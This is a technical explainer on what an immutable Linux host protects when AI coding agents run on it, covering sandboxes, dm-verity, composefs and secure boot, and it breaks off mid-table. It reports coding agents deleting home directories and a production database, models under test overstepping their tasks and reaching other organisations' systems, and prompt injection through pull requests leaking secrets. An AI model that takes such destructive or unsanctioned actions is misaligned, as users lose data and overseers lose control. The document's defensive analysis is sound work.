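# AI agents on an immutable operating system: what the host is protected from and what it is not

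## The agent, its sandbox and the host: terms and threat model

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program called the agent process. The model produces only text, and the agent process runs the commands in that text, edits files and calls outside services. An immutable operating system keeps its program files read-only while the machine runs. To change them, an administrator builds a new system image, which is the complete, versioned set of operating system files from which the machine boots, and switches the machine to it.

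Engineers have begun to run AI agents on immutable operating systems because an agent cannot damage what it cannot write to. But the machine also holds files that must stay writable and keys to outside services, and all its programs depend on one shared kernel. The protection therefore depends on how much of the possible harm would require changing the read-only part.

### What the agent process does

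Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent process sends the request to the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers, not the developer's machine. The model returns text containing a command, such as one to list the project's files. The agent process runs the command, sends the output to the model, receives the next command, and continues until the model's output indicates that the work is finished. A task can take dozens of these rounds, and in many deployments no person approves each one.

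While working, the agent installs software packages, compiles code and runs scripts written by strangers. In *Layered sandboxing for AI agents* (2026), Eitan Geiger of Red Hat observes that an agent needs shell commands, file access and network calls, which are exactly the capabilities of a program that an attacker has taken over. The agent and the compromised program differ in how they use those capabilities.

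*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, separates what a model decides from what happens when that decision reaches the operating system. A well-behaved model can still run a disastrous command if nothing limits what commands can do, and an attacker who has completely misled the model gains nothing if the system refuses the action. The operating system resources at risk are files, processes, the network, and any credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) the agent can reach.

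### User accounts, root and the kernel

The host is the machine and operating system on which the agent process runs. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, disks and network hardware. Other programs normally cannot access the hardware directly. To open a file or a connection, a program sends the kernel a request, called a system call, and the kernel checks whether the program's user account has permission.

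Here, a user account is an identity that the kernel attaches to processes and files. Administrators often create one for a single service rather than for a person. Root is the administrator's account and is exempt from most ordinary permission checks. Linux also divides root's power into separate rights called capabilities, which an administrator can grant one at a time.

Since May 2026 the Linux kernel's developers have had a written account of which separations they commit to maintaining. Tarreau (2026) proposed it in *Documentation*, a patch to the kernel's manuals, because automated bug-finding tools had increased the number of security reports, most of which described ordinary bugs. Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, then merged the text, as Linuxiac reported in *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines*.

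*The Linux Kernel threat model*, in the Linux kernel documentation, states that, by default, an unprivileged user can keep files, memory, running processes and communications out of reach of other unprivileged users. It also states that a user without special capabilities cannot alter the kernel's configuration or memory, change how other users see the file system, reconfigure the network or bring the machine down.

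These promises protect one account from another but do not separate programs running under the same account. If a developer starts an agent from her own account with no further restriction, the agent can read her keys and delete her photographs even if the kernel works correctly. Docker, a company that makes container software, describes a case from December 2025 in which a user asked Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to clean up an old repository and reported that the agent had wiped the whole home directory. The account owned those files, so the kernel would have allowed the deletion.

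The kernel developers do not count anything root does on the host itself as a vulnerability, nor any action by a user who already holds the capability for it. One such capability lets its holder load new code into the kernel. Unless the distribution restricts this, an attacker who has become root can run code in the kernel without exploiting another flaw.

The kernel developers also exclude several matters that they leave to the administrator: outdated kernels, loose permissions, deliberately weakened settings and the choice of which disk images to mount. They offer mitigations for faulty processors on a best-effort basis, without a guarantee. They classify a bug that is useful only after another boundary has been breached as a weakness, not a vulnerability. All of these terms apply to an immutable host, because it runs the same kernel as any other Linux machine.

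### Containers, virtual machines and the sandbox

Account permissions are coarse, so developers add a sandbox, which restricts the agent process's use of files, the network, devices and system calls. They commonly build it from a container, a virtual machine or both.

A container is a group of ordinary processes to which the kernel shows a restricted view of the machine. The processes see their own file tree, list of running programs and network connection, but they share the machine's kernel. A rootless container is started by an ordinary account, and a program that appears to be root inside it has no root rights outside. The mechanism is called a user namespace. According to the kernel developers' document, a user can hold every capability inside the namespace but cannot use them to set the host's clock, load code into the kernel or mount a disk.

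A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, the guest kernel. The processor's virtualisation features and a host program called the virtual machine monitor isolate the virtual machine from the host. A microVM is a small virtual machine that isolates a single workload. Geiger explains that code exploiting a kernel flaw attacks the host's kernel if it runs in a container, but only the guest kernel if it runs in a virtual machine. He adds that a virtual machine does not inspect what the workload sends over the network, so it lets through both calls to the model provider and uploads of stolen keys.

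A sandbox escape is any effect outside the sandbox that its policy was meant to forbid. Harm can occur without an escape, for example when an agent deletes the contents of a code repository that the policy lets it write to.

### What makes an operating system immutable

Programmers call data "immutable" if a program can replace it but cannot edit it. *Distro Walk*, in Linux Magazine, applies the word to operating systems with a read-only core that an update replaces during a restart, either completely or not at all. Many such systems keep earlier versions, and an administrator can choose one at boot if the new one fails.

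The magazine adds that not even root can alter the core, which is too strong. Many of these systems permit root access. On Vanilla OS, as of December 2025, root on the host could delete a file the machine needed to start, according to *Dev/immutable*, a wiki page from the makers of Kicksecure, a security-focused Linux distribution. The page also compares various projects' definitions of "immutable" and finds no agreement among them. It quotes a critic who prefers the term "image based" because these systems keep persistent writable areas that can hold privileged code.

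Fedora's documentation for its bootc systems, which Kicksecure quotes, is more exact. On a deployed machine, every directory is read-only except /etc, which holds configuration, and /var, which holds the data that programs produce as they run. Home directories on these systems are also under /var. The files in /etc and /var make up the writable state, which is everything on the host that can still change while it runs. The term "immutable" applies to the program files but not to the writable state.

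The main families of immutable operating systems differ mostly in purpose, though in some the kernel also verifies the system image as it reads it. Fedora bootc lets an administrator define a whole bootable system, including the kernel, in the same kind of file that describes a container. Fedora Silverblue is a desktop system that receives updates as complete images through rpm-ostree. openSUSE MicroOS, mainly a server system for running containers, writes each update to a new snapshot of the file system and switches to it at the next restart. Bottlerocket, from Amazon Web Services, contains little beyond what a server needs to run containers. Talos, from Sidero Labs, exists only to run the cluster manager Kubernetes. It has no shell, so administrators control it through an API.

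### The example machine

In 2026 Sally Ann O'Malley, an engineer at Red Hat, built a prototype immutable host for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. She had been setting up virtual machines and installing packages on them by hand, which makes machines that start out alike become different over time. She writes that a conventional system mixes the agent's software, the system's packages, the configuration and the secrets together in one writable file system, and that it is hard to work out what changed after a failure.

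A dozen machines in a lab boot identical system files from an image. To update them, the administrator places a new image on a server. Each machine compares the new image's digest, a short fingerprint of its contents, with that of its current image. It then downloads what differs and restarts into the new version. The agent's state, its secrets and the administrators' login keys carry over. O'Malley lists a smaller attack surface among her aims, but much of her argument is about maintenance. The prototype is a community project, not a Red Hat product.

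The example machine follows her design:

- A Fedora bootc image supplies the operating system, including Podman, the software that runs containers.
- The agent process runs in a rootless Podman container, under a user account that exists for it alone.
- One directory in that account's home holds all of the agent's state. It is writable and survives updates.
- A model API key authorises calls to the language model. The administrator adds it after the first boot, so it never forms part of the image.
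- A Git token lets the agent fetch and change code on a hosting service such as GitHub.
- A package proxy fetches software packages from public registries on the agent's behalf.

O'Malley's prototype has no package proxy. Its gateway acts as a credential broker for GitHub, so the agent can work without a raw token. The example machine starts with a simpler but riskier arrangement, in which the agent holds the token itself.

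### Four ways an agent becomes a threat

The simplest cause of damage is a mistake. On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the infrastructure behind DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, when Claude Code deleted it during a clean-up. He published a full account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, under the name alexeyondata.

Grigorev was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a state file. The state file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud account as empty, and the agent began to build a second copy of everything. Grigorev noticed, stopped the run and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from the old computer so that the agent could compare it with the current one. The agent unpacked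 the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. It then switched to deleting through Terraform, which it called cleaner and simpler, but the old state file listed the real platform.

The deletion took the database, with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and the network and servers around it. The automatic snapshots went too. Amazon's support staff eventually found one snapshot that Grigorev could not see from his own console, and restored it about 24 hours after the loss. A single table in it held 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to the set-up error on the new laptop. Grigorev blames himself for more than that: he had let the agent run destructive commands without reviewing the plan, and he had never fully tested whether his backups would restore. (The agent had advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from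 the old. He wanted to save five or ten dollars a month.)

No attacker took part, and the agent used only access Grigorev had given it. An immutable system on his laptop would not have prevented the loss, because everything he lost was on Amazon's servers and the agent had working credentials for them.

Other mistakes damage the host itself. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux, a lead developer of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explained that the model had tried to define a temporary directory and deleted the user's home directory by mistake, most often when the user had granted full access and turned off the sandbox (quoted in Willison, 2026). The technology investor Matt Shumer said he had lost almost all the files on his Mac, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*. OpenAI called serious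 failures uncommon, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

Home directories are writable on an immutable system too, so a read-only image would not have protected these files. There is less evidence of agents damaging the operating system itself. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a Codex user, lasertiger, complained of damage to systemd, the program that starts and supervises other programs on most Linux machines. The report is unverified, but read-only program files are most obviously useful against this kind of accident.

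An attacker can also cause harm deliberately, by hiding instructions in what the agent reads. This is called prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its user's request and the contents of a file or web page as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell which parts carry authority. Coding agents routinely review pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), apply patches and read bug reports, and Geiger of Red Hat points out that each of these tasks gives attackers an opening. He cites research that Microsoft published in June 2026, in which instructions hidden in pull requests could make automated build agents leak secrets.

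A malicious package can cause harm without influencing the model's behavior. Packages can run code during installation or when a program first uses them, and on the example machine that code has the same rights as the agent inside its container. The package proxy restricts how packages arrive, but it does not make their contents safe.

Flaws in the agent's own software can have the same effect. Rashidi confirmed two in Claude Code, both now fixed, that took effect after a user opened an unfamiliar project but before the user decided whether to trust it. One let the project's code run, and the other let a malicious project send out data, including API keys. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that rewards researchers for finding new vulnerabilities, entrants demonstrated flaws in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

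The remaining cause is a model that oversteps its task to reach a goal. Mild overstepping is common. Rashidi cites measurements in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts, and found that none of the access-control papers in his survey dealt with the problem. OpenAI disclosed a severe case in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which models under test acted against the goals of their assigned tasks and reached other organisations' systems. A mistake is usually not repeated on purpose, but a model pursuing a goal can try another route when a restriction blocks the first, so it probes the restrictions much as an attacker would.

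### Levels of access and kinds of harm

The kernel grants or refuses a process's request based on that process's rights, whichever of the four causes lay behind the request. To judge what protection an immutable system adds, a defender can therefore ignore the cause and look at how much control the harmful code has gained. Four levels are enough to describe that control.

1. Code inside the sandbox. The agent on the example machine starts here, and so does any package that it installs. Root inside the container is still level 1. So is control of a guest kernel, if the sandbox is a virtual machine, because neither brings any rights on the host.
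2. Code under the agent's user account on the host. The sandbox's restrictions have gone and the account's permissions remain. An agent that runs without a sandbox starts at this level, as in the GPT-5.6 deletions.
3. Root on the host. Ordinary permissions no longer hold the code back. What remains is whatever the kernel enforces against root as well.
4. Control of the host's kernel. The kernel carries out the checks at the other levels, so at this one the operating system has no check left that an attacker could not switch off.

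Moving up requires a software flaw, a configuration error or a privileged tool, meaning a program or service that the agent can call and that has more rights on the host than the agent has. The agent can skip levels, since a kernel flaw can lead from level 1 straight to level 4. It can also sometimes do serious harm without moving up. On the example machine, it can use the Git token from level 1.

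The harms fall into five kinds. The first is reading private data on the host, such as the source code in the agent's state directory, the API key or another account's files. The second is altering the system, which means changing the host's programs, configuration or kernel. The third is persistence, which means that an attacker's code or access survives a restart, an update or a reinstallation. A stolen Git token counts as persistence because reinstalling the host does not revoke it.

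Reaching other machines means using the host's network connection or credentials against another system, such as a code repository, a cloud account or a server on the same network. Stopping service means the host or the agent no longer works because of deleted files, exhausted memory or a crash. One event can belong to several kinds. Grigorev's agent reached other machines and stopped the service they provided, while the operating system on his laptop stayed intact.

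Four levels and five kinds of harm give twenty combinations. A read-only system image can matter a great deal in some of them and not at all in others.

| Level of access | Reading data | Altering the system | Persistence | Reaching other machines | Stopping service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: code inside the sandbox | | | | | |
| 2: the agent's user account on the host | | | | | |
| 3: root on the host | | | | | |
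| 4: control of the host's kernel | | | | | |

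## How the system image is kept unchanged

Vendors use "immutable" for three independent protections. The kernel can mount the program files read-only. It can also check their contents against hashes as it reads them. The firmware can refuse to start an operating system that lacks a valid signature. Some immutable systems enforce only the read-only mount by default, which gives little protection against an attacker with root.

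### Read-only mounts

Mounting a file system attaches it to the machine's directory tree. If the mount is read-only, the kernel refuses all writes through it, even those by root. On the example machine, an agent that has escaped into its own account (level 2) therefore cannot change a program in /usr. It could not do so on a conventional Linux machine either, because root owns those files and ordinary permissions protect them. The read-only mount mainly adds protection against root's mistakes, such as a script with administrator rights that writes to the wrong directory.

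A hostile root (level 3) can often undo the read-only mount, because root controls how the kernel attaches file systems. Fedora's image-based systems have long relied on a tool called OSTree. CentOS developers point out that on a plain OSTree system, root can make /usr writable again and make lasting changes there. The desktop versions kept the top-level directory on a writable mount and set a flag on it to prevent accidental changes, according to Fedora's *Enabling composefs by default for Atomic Desktops*, but root could clear that flag.

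Some file system formats, such as EROFS, do not support writing, so root cannot make the mount writable. Root can still write directly to the underlying disk, or mount something else over a directory so that programs find different files there until the next restart. ArchWiki's *dm-verity* recommends access-control systems such as SELinux and AppArmor to guard against such mounts. Fedora deliberately supports a limited version of them through an optional setting, which lets root add top-level directories in a separate view of the file system while other processes still see a read-only one.

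A read-only mount therefore protects the image at levels 1 and 2 but may only delay an attacker at level 3. Preventing that attacker from altering the image unnoticed requires checking its contents.

### dm-verity and the hash tree

A hash function computes digests like those that the example machine compares during an update. Changing a single bit of the data changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct different data with the same digest under a modern function such as SHA-256. The kernel feature dm-verity uses digests to check a whole disk partition. The Linux kernel documentation, in *dm-verity*, sets out how it works:

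1. **Data blocks.** A build tool divides the image into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and computes a digest for each.
2. **Hash tree.** The tool packs these digests into hash blocks and computes a digest for each hash block. It repeats this until a single hash block remains.
3. **Root hash.** The digest of that last block is the root hash. The kernel receives it when it sets up the partition and has to trust it, because nothing further up the tree can confirm it.
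4. **Check on reading.** When a program needs a block that is not in memory, the kernel reads the block from disk, computes its digest and compares the result with the tree. It checks the hash blocks in the same way, up to the root hash or to a hash block that it has already verified.
5. **Response to a mismatch.** By default the read fails and the program receives an error. An administrator can instead make the machine restart or halt, or can have the kernel log the problem and return the data anyway.

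Suppose an attacker with root writes directly to the partition and changes one instruction in the login program. The digest of the changed block no longer matches the one stored in the hash tree. The attacker can correct that entry, but this changes the hash block containing it, whose digest is stored in the layer above. Each correction moves the mismatch up one layer, until the top hash block no longer matches the root hash, which the kernel received from elsewhere.

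The tree is small. SHA-256 digests are 32 bytes long, so a hash block of 4,096 bytes holds 128 of them. For an image of 4 GiB, the layers are as follows:

| Layer | Calculation | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 4 GiB ÷ 4,096 bytes | 1,048,576 |
| Lowest hash layer | 1,048,576 ÷ 128 | 8,192 |
| Middle hash layer | 8,192 ÷ 128 | 64 |
| Top hash layer | 64 digests fit in one block | 1 |

The tree has 8,192 + 64 + 1 = 8,257 blocks, which take up about 32 MiB, or 0.8% of the size of the image. To check the first block it reads after starting, the kernel needs that block and one hash block from each layer. It computes four digests over 16 KiB of data, whereas checking the whole image would mean hashing 4 GiB. It then keeps the verified hash blocks in memory, so most blocks that follow in sequence need only one digest each.

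Because a single check takes little computation, the kernel can check data every time it reads the data from disk. A check only at startup would miss anything an attacker wrote to the disk afterwards. The kernel has an option for slow machines that verifies each data block only the first time it is read. According to the documentation, this option detects tampering that happened while the machine was off, but not tampering while it runs.

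Bottlerocket protects its root file system with dm-verity and restarts the machine if a block doesn't match its digest, according to *Restricted Filesystem*, which covers version 1.21. That page says the check happens after every write, but the kernel documentation says it happens when data is read, and a dm-verity partition accepts no writes. Restarting prevents programs from running on damaged data, but it also lets an attacker who can write to the raw disk stop the machine by damaging a block that the system needs. The kernel's developers note that the restart option needs other software to avoid an endless loop of restarts. The kernel also offers error correction, which uses redundant data to repair limited damage, and it checks each repaired block against its digest before using it.

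If the attacker cannot change the root hash, dm-verity protects the image at level 3. An attacker with root can make parts of the image unreadable but cannot make the kernel accept altered contents. dm-verity fails at level 4, as does every check the kernel performs.

### What plain OSTree leaves unchecked

dm-verity works on a partition, and the size of a partition is hard to change later. Colin Walters raised this objection on a kernel mailing list. As Walters (2019), in *Some questions/thoughts on fs-verity*, put it, the builder has to commit to a size that the operating system can never outgrow. He preferred to store the system as files, which makes it easy to keep three or more versions on one disk, so that downloading an update does not cost the administrator the version to fall back on.

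OSTree stores each file once, in a repository, under a name derived from a digest. A deployment is a directory tree for one version of the system, and its entries are hard links (extra names) for files in the repository. Two versions share every file that did not change between them. At startup, the boot loader passes the kernel a list of settings, called the kernel command line, which specifies the deployment to use.

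For each version, the builder signs a record called a commit, which includes a digest covering everything in the deployment. According to Larsson's *Using Composefs in OSTree* (2022), OSTree checks the files against that digest only while downloading and deploying them. Hashing the whole system at every start would take too long, so OSTree does not detect a file that an attacker changes after the update.

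The kernel's fs-verity feature solves part of this for individual files. It builds a hash tree for a file, permanently blocks writes to the file's contents, and checks each block as it is read from disk. The root hash alone doesn't uniquely identify a file, according to the kernel's documentation (distributed as Debian's *fsverity.rst*). A small file could consist of exactly the bytes in the top hash block of a large one, and both would then have the same root hash. The kernel therefore computes the file's digest by hashing the root hash together with the file's size and a few other settings.

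But fs-verity protects only a file's contents. Root can still rename or delete a protected file, or change its owner and permissions. Walters noted that an attacker could add a malicious entry to the directory that lists the services to start, or change the owner and permissions of a genuine program so that it runs with root's rights. Larsson found the same gap in OSTree with fs-verity turned on, where root could still add, remove or replace files in a deployment.

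### What composefs checks, and when

Larsson and Giuseppe Scrivano developed composefs to close that gap. It moves the names, directories, owners and permissions from the deployment directory into a single read-only file, the metadata image. For each ordinary file, the metadata image also records where its contents are stored in the repository and the digest they must have. The kernel's overlayfs, which combines several file systems into one view, joins the metadata image to the repository. The resulting mount has no writable layer, so root cannot remount it as writable.

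Descriptions of composefs differ on how much it verifies at startup. *Sealing with composefs* (2026) and the kernel's documentation together describe three separate checks.

At mount time, the startup code compares the metadata image's fs-verity digest with the expected digest from the kernel's command line. The check takes the same short time whatever the image's size, because the kernel does not have to hash the file again. It does not read the programs' contents.

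When a program opens a file, overlayfs compares the digest in the metadata image with the digest of the stored contents. If they differ, or if the stored file has no fs-verity protection, opening the file fails with an error. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this comparison happens every time a file is opened, but Larsson's kernel code skips it for a file that the kernel has already marked in memory as verified.

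When the program reads the file, fs-verity checks each block that comes from the disk. It checks the metadata image the same way, so a later change to a name or a permission also produces an error.

bootc's *composefs backend* is less exact. It describes a comparison at startup between the expected digest and the mounted root file system, and concludes that the machine will start only if the file system matches exactly what the builder signed. In fact the machine can start with a damaged program on its disk. Nothing detects the damage until someone opens that program or reads the damaged part of it.

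The checks also depend on a setting. Overlayfs ignores digests by default. It compares any digests it finds in "on" mode, but it rejects a file that has none only in "require" mode. composefs uses "require" in its strict configuration, but the setting on the kernel's command line can also select a lax one that skips the comparisons at mount and when a file is opened. OSTree also offers a basic configuration that guards against accidental changes, and its developers document comparing stored files only for two stricter ones. A system "with composefs" may therefore have no protection against a hostile root user beyond the read-only mount.

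In strict mode, and with a trustworthy digest for the metadata image, composefs resists level 3 nearly as well as dm-verity does. The one difference is that with dm-verity, the kernel verifies every block before its file system code interprets it. The composefs repository sits on an ordinary writable file system, such as ext4 or Btrfs, and the kernel has to interpret that file system's own structures without verifying them. An attacker who can write to the raw disk could damage those structures to exploit a flaw in the kernel. Walters raised this danger for fs-verity in 2019, and composefs does not remove it.

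### From the firmware to the root hash

Both methods rely on a root hash that the kernel receives at startup. An attacker who can change this hash can modify the image, compute a new hash tree and supply the matching root hash, and every check will then succeed. Protecting the root hash requires a signature, and something has to verify that signature before the operating system runs.

On a modern PC, the checks begin in the firmware, the software built into the main board, which runs before anything on the disk. The firmware stores a set of public keys. With Secure Boot on, it starts a boot loader only if one of those keys verifies the loader's signature. The boot loader then selects a kernel, whose signature must also be valid.

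To start, the kernel also needs a command line and an initrd, a small temporary file system that contains the programs for finding and mounting the real one. In a unified kernel image, the builder packs the kernel, the initrd and the command line into one file and signs them together. The root hash is part of the command line, so the signature covers it. The initrd sets up dm-verity or composefs with that hash and then hands over to the main system. The signature, which is verified with a key in the firmware, therefore indirectly covers every block in the image.

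Building such an image with composefs raises a circular problem, because the unified kernel image is part of the system image but must contain the system image's digest. The build tools avoid this by emptying the boot directory before they compute the digest. The hash tree therefore doesn't cover that directory's contents, and the Secure Boot signature protects them instead.

If any piece of the chain is unsigned, the rest gives little protection. In *Fitting Everything Together* (2022), systemd developer Lennart Poettering called the large Linux distributions' use of Secure Boot mostly "security theater" because they signed the kernel but not the initrd, which runs right after it with full privileges. An attacker with access to the disk could change the initrd without detection and capture the password that unlocks the rest of the disk.

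On the example machine, the same gap would let an attacker with root install an initrd that skips the composefs checks. The firmware would accept the boot loader and the kernel because both would still be genuine. The altered initrd would then mount a system the attacker had prepared, leaving the 4 GiB of hashed programs on the disk unused.

A valid signature also does not show that an image is current, because an old version with a known flaw keeps its signature. As a partial remedy, OSTree's developers suggest creating a new key pair for every build. The builder puts the public key in the initrd, signs the commit with the private key, and then destroys the private key. Each initrd can start only the version of the system built with it, so an attacker cannot combine a repaired initrd with an older, flawed system. The attacker could still start an old initrd with its matching old system for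 as long as the firmware accepts the old signature.

Someone with physical access might switch Secure Boot off. To guard against this, Poettering's design uses a TPM, a security chip that releases a key only to approved software. The key decrypts the writable part of the disk, so a machine that starts unapproved software cannot read the stored data or make undetected changes.

The hash checks protect the running session, and the signed chain protects the next boot. An attacker at level 3 can overwrite the boot files, but the firmware will not run the altered files. Even an attacker at level 4 cannot make an altered kernel or system image survive a restart, provided that the firmware is sound and accepts no vulnerable older version. The chain covers only the image as built, not the rest of the disk, which includes any system extensions (add-ons that place extra files in /usr) and the settings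 that determine which updates the machine trusts.

### Data already in memory

Reading from a disk is slow, so the kernel keeps copies of file contents in memory, in the page cache, and programs normally read and run from those copies. The kernel verifies a block before it makes the cached copy available. According to the text that Debian distributes, fs-verity checks every read except those the kernel can answer with cached data it has already verified. If an agent runs the same shell program a thousand times, the kernel may check that program's blocks only once.

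When memory runs short, the kernel discards cached blocks. The next time a program needs one of them, the kernel reads it from the disk and checks it again. This repeated check catches a disk that returns good data at first and altered data later, which a single check before use would miss.

Nothing checks the copy while it stays in memory. The design depends on nothing being able to modify the cached contents of a read-only file. A kernel flaw can make such a change possible, so page-cache flaws are a danger to immutable hosts too. The altered program would run even though every block on the disk still matched the hash tree. The alteration would last until the kernel dropped the copy or the machine restarted.

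### Default settings compared

The following table compares what four immutable systems enforce without extra configuration.

| System | Form of the read-only image | Hash check by default | Signature on the image by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedora and CentOS bootc | composefs | fs-verity where the file system has it enabled, but no trusted root hash | Not enforced |
| Bottlerocket | dm-verity partition | Each block as it comes off the disk; a mismatch restarts the machine | Depends on the variant |
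| Talos | Compressed image that runs from memory | None on each read | Optional, with the Secure Boot version of the installer |
| openSUSE MicroOS | Read-only Btrfs snapshot | Btrfs checksums, which detect accidental damage | Secure Boot can cover the boot loader and kernel, but not the snapshot |

The entries for Talos and MicroOS, and the one on Bottlerocket's signatures, are less certain than the others because they are based on general knowledge of these systems, not their current documentation. An administrator should confirm them for the release in use.

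The Btrfs checksums in the MicroOS row can detect corruption from a failing disk, but not deliberate changes by an attacker with root access. Btrfs stores a checksum for each block, and if the attacker changes a file in the usual way, Btrfs stores a new checksum that matches. Detecting a deliberate change requires a reference value that the attacker cannot rewrite, such as the trusted root hash of a hash tree.

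The example machine uses a Fedora bootc image with its default settings. Upstream bootc leaves enabling composefs to the image builder, as bootc's *Filesystem* explains. Fedora enables it, but in "unsigned" mode. Because composefs is enabled, root cannot simply make /usr writable. However, root can replace the repository and the metadata image on the writable file system underneath, and in unsigned mode no signature check at the next start would detect the change.

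Verification also depends on the file system that the administrator chose during installation. As of Linux 6.17, fs-verity works on ext4, f2fs and Btrfs, but not on XFS, which the composefs developers list among the usual places to store a repository. If the administrator formatted the example machine's disk with XFS, the kernel would not verify the contents of the system image.

To protect against a hostile root, the administrator could build a sealed image, bootc's name for the full chain with a signed unified kernel image and composefs in strict mode. Bootc's developers call this feature experimental and unsuitable for production. Among its known problems, it does not remove old deployments and requires the administrator to turn off SELinux enforcement. This makes it a poor choice for a machine that runs an agent. Fedora uses SELinux to confine containers, so turning off enforcement would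 weaken the agent's confinement, and the protection gained would matter only after the agent had escaped.

Fedora's desktop developers reached the testing stage in 2026. The images announced in Ravier (2026), *Sealed Fedora Atomic Desktop bootable container images*, have a complete signed chain, but it is not signed with Fedora's official keys. To make debugging easier, the images accept remote logins and have a root account without a password. Ravier warns against using them in production.

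## What a read-only system prevents, and at which level of access

Ordinary permissions already stop an account without root from changing system files. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a case from October 2025 in which the developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code, running on Ubuntu inside Windows, had begun deleting everything from the top of the file tree down. His logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for /bin, /boot and /etc, where the files belonged to root. Files belonging to his own account had no such protection, and an immutable system would have given him much the same result.

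A read-only image therefore makes a difference mainly at level 3, against both attackers and mistakes. An agent can reach that level without an escape if an administrator gives it root to maintain the host.

### Four cases on two hosts

Suppose the lab also keeps a conventional Fedora server beside the example machine, running the same agent in an identical rootless container. The table compares what happens when code running as root acts on each host.

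| Action with root | Conventional host | Immutable host | After restarting the immutable host | Lost on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken recursive deletion | Programs, configuration and data go | Programs survive; configuration and data go | No change | Home directories and the agent's state |
| Replaced system program | Succeeds and lasts | Ordinary writes fail; a temporary layer can hide the original | The original returns, unless root altered the stored image | Anything the false program read or sent |
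| Added kernel module | Loads, unless the kernel demands a signature | The same | The module leaves memory, but a startup entry can reload it | Anything the module read or changed |
| Unplanned package installation | Succeeds and lasts | Fails, or goes into the temporary layer | The program goes; changes in /etc and /var stay | Whatever the installation scripts sent out |

A recursive deletion removes a directory and everything beneath it, so one wrong path can destroy a lot of data. The agent that wiped a home directory in December 2025 had accidentally added it to a list of three project folders to delete, according to the explanation that Willison (2025) quotes. If an agent with root access made a similar mistake at the top of the file tree, the conventional server would have to be reinstalled. On the example machine, the kernel refuses every deletion under /usr but allows deletions in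 /etc and in /var, which contains the home directories. The machine may then fail to start properly, because it needs the deleted configuration. In Poettering's design, described in *Fitting Everything Together*, /usr alone contains enough for the machine to boot with an otherwise empty file system and recreate the missing directories and accounts, but the user's data would still be gone.

On the conventional server, an attacker with root access can replace a system program, such as the one that handles logins, and the false copy runs whenever somebody uses the program, until an update or reinstallation removes it. The example machine blocks that write, but root can use bootc to lay a temporary writable layer over /usr, a feature meant for adding debugging tools. The system discards this layer at the next restart, so the attacker would have to repeat the change after every restart, and would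 need a foothold in the writable state to do so. A more capable attacker could alter the stored image underneath, and Fedora would not detect the change under its default settings.

A kernel module is code that root can load into the running kernel, for instance to support a new device. A read-only mount does not by itself prevent root from loading a malicious module. Root cannot add one to the system's own modules, which are in the read-only image, but can load one from a writable directory. If the kernel accepts the malicious module, the attacker has moved from level 3 to level 4.

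An unplanned package installation usually involves no malice. The agent finds that a tracing tool is missing and installs it. If it does so inside the container, the result is the same on both hosts. If it has root on the conventional server and installs the tool there, the server no longer matches the other machines in the lab. On the example machine, the installation fails unless somebody has added the temporary layer. With that layer, the program disappears at the next restart, but bootc's developers warn that packages commonly change /etc and /var and that these changes persist. The machine can therefore keep the configuration of a program it no longer has. To add the tool properly, the administrator puts it in the file that defines the image or runs it in a container.

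### Lockdown, SELinux and a smaller system

Immutable systems often ship with other protections, whose effects are easily mistaken for those of the read-only image. An administrator can use all of these protections on a conventional host too.

Kernel lockdown determines what happens to the added module. Matthew Garrett, who worked on the feature for seven years, explained in 2020 that the boundary between root, a privileged user, and the kernel had historically been very porous. Root could, for example, load modules or write to the kernel's memory through a special device file. Lockdown's integrity mode stops root from using such interfaces to modify the running kernel. Its confidentiality mode also stops root from reading kernel memory, which disables many tracing tools. Garrett recommends integrity mode for general-purpose distributions.

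According to the Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)*, a locked-down kernel loads only modules that have a valid signature or that another integrity mechanism has verified. It applies the same rule to any kernel that root tries to start without going through the firmware. Some kernels and distributions do not turn lockdown on automatically when a machine starts with Secure Boot, although the manual says this happens, so an administrator should check the setting. AWS's *Security features of Bottlerocket, an open source Linux-based operating system* notes that earlier variants of Bottlerocket left lockdown off, while newer ones use integrity mode.

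A commenter on Garrett's post asked what good an unmodified kernel does if root can still modify the shell. Hash checks on the system image partly address this problem, provided that root cannot change the hash they start from. The checks in turn depend on lockdown, because without it root could patch the running kernel to skip them.

SELinux protects files that have to stay writable. It labels every process and file, and its rules specify what processes with one label may do to objects with another. The kernel refuses any action that the rules do not allow, even if the process runs as root. On Bottlerocket, dm-verity protects the root file system and SELinux protects the rest, with different rules for logs, container images and configuration. This protection is more flexible than a read-only mount but weaker, because a sufficiently privileged user can change a file's label.

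Bottlerocket's image also contains no shells, script interpreters or package managers. Administrators normally work through a control container, and must enable a separate admin container before they can log in remotely over SSH. An attacker who escapes onto such a host finds few tools there. This helps only a little on a machine that runs a coding agent, because the agent's own container needs a shell and interpreters, and code that escapes can bring its own programs. The example machine has a shell and accepts remote logins, as O'Malley's prototype does.

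### What stopped each attempt on Bottlerocket

AWS engineers attacked Bottlerocket in five demonstrations, with logs dated August and September 2021. The demonstrations began with different levels of access, so they do not form a single attack.

| Attempt | Starting position | Result | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite part of the root file system's hash data | Root on the host | Write succeeded; the machine restarted and became unusable | dm-verity |
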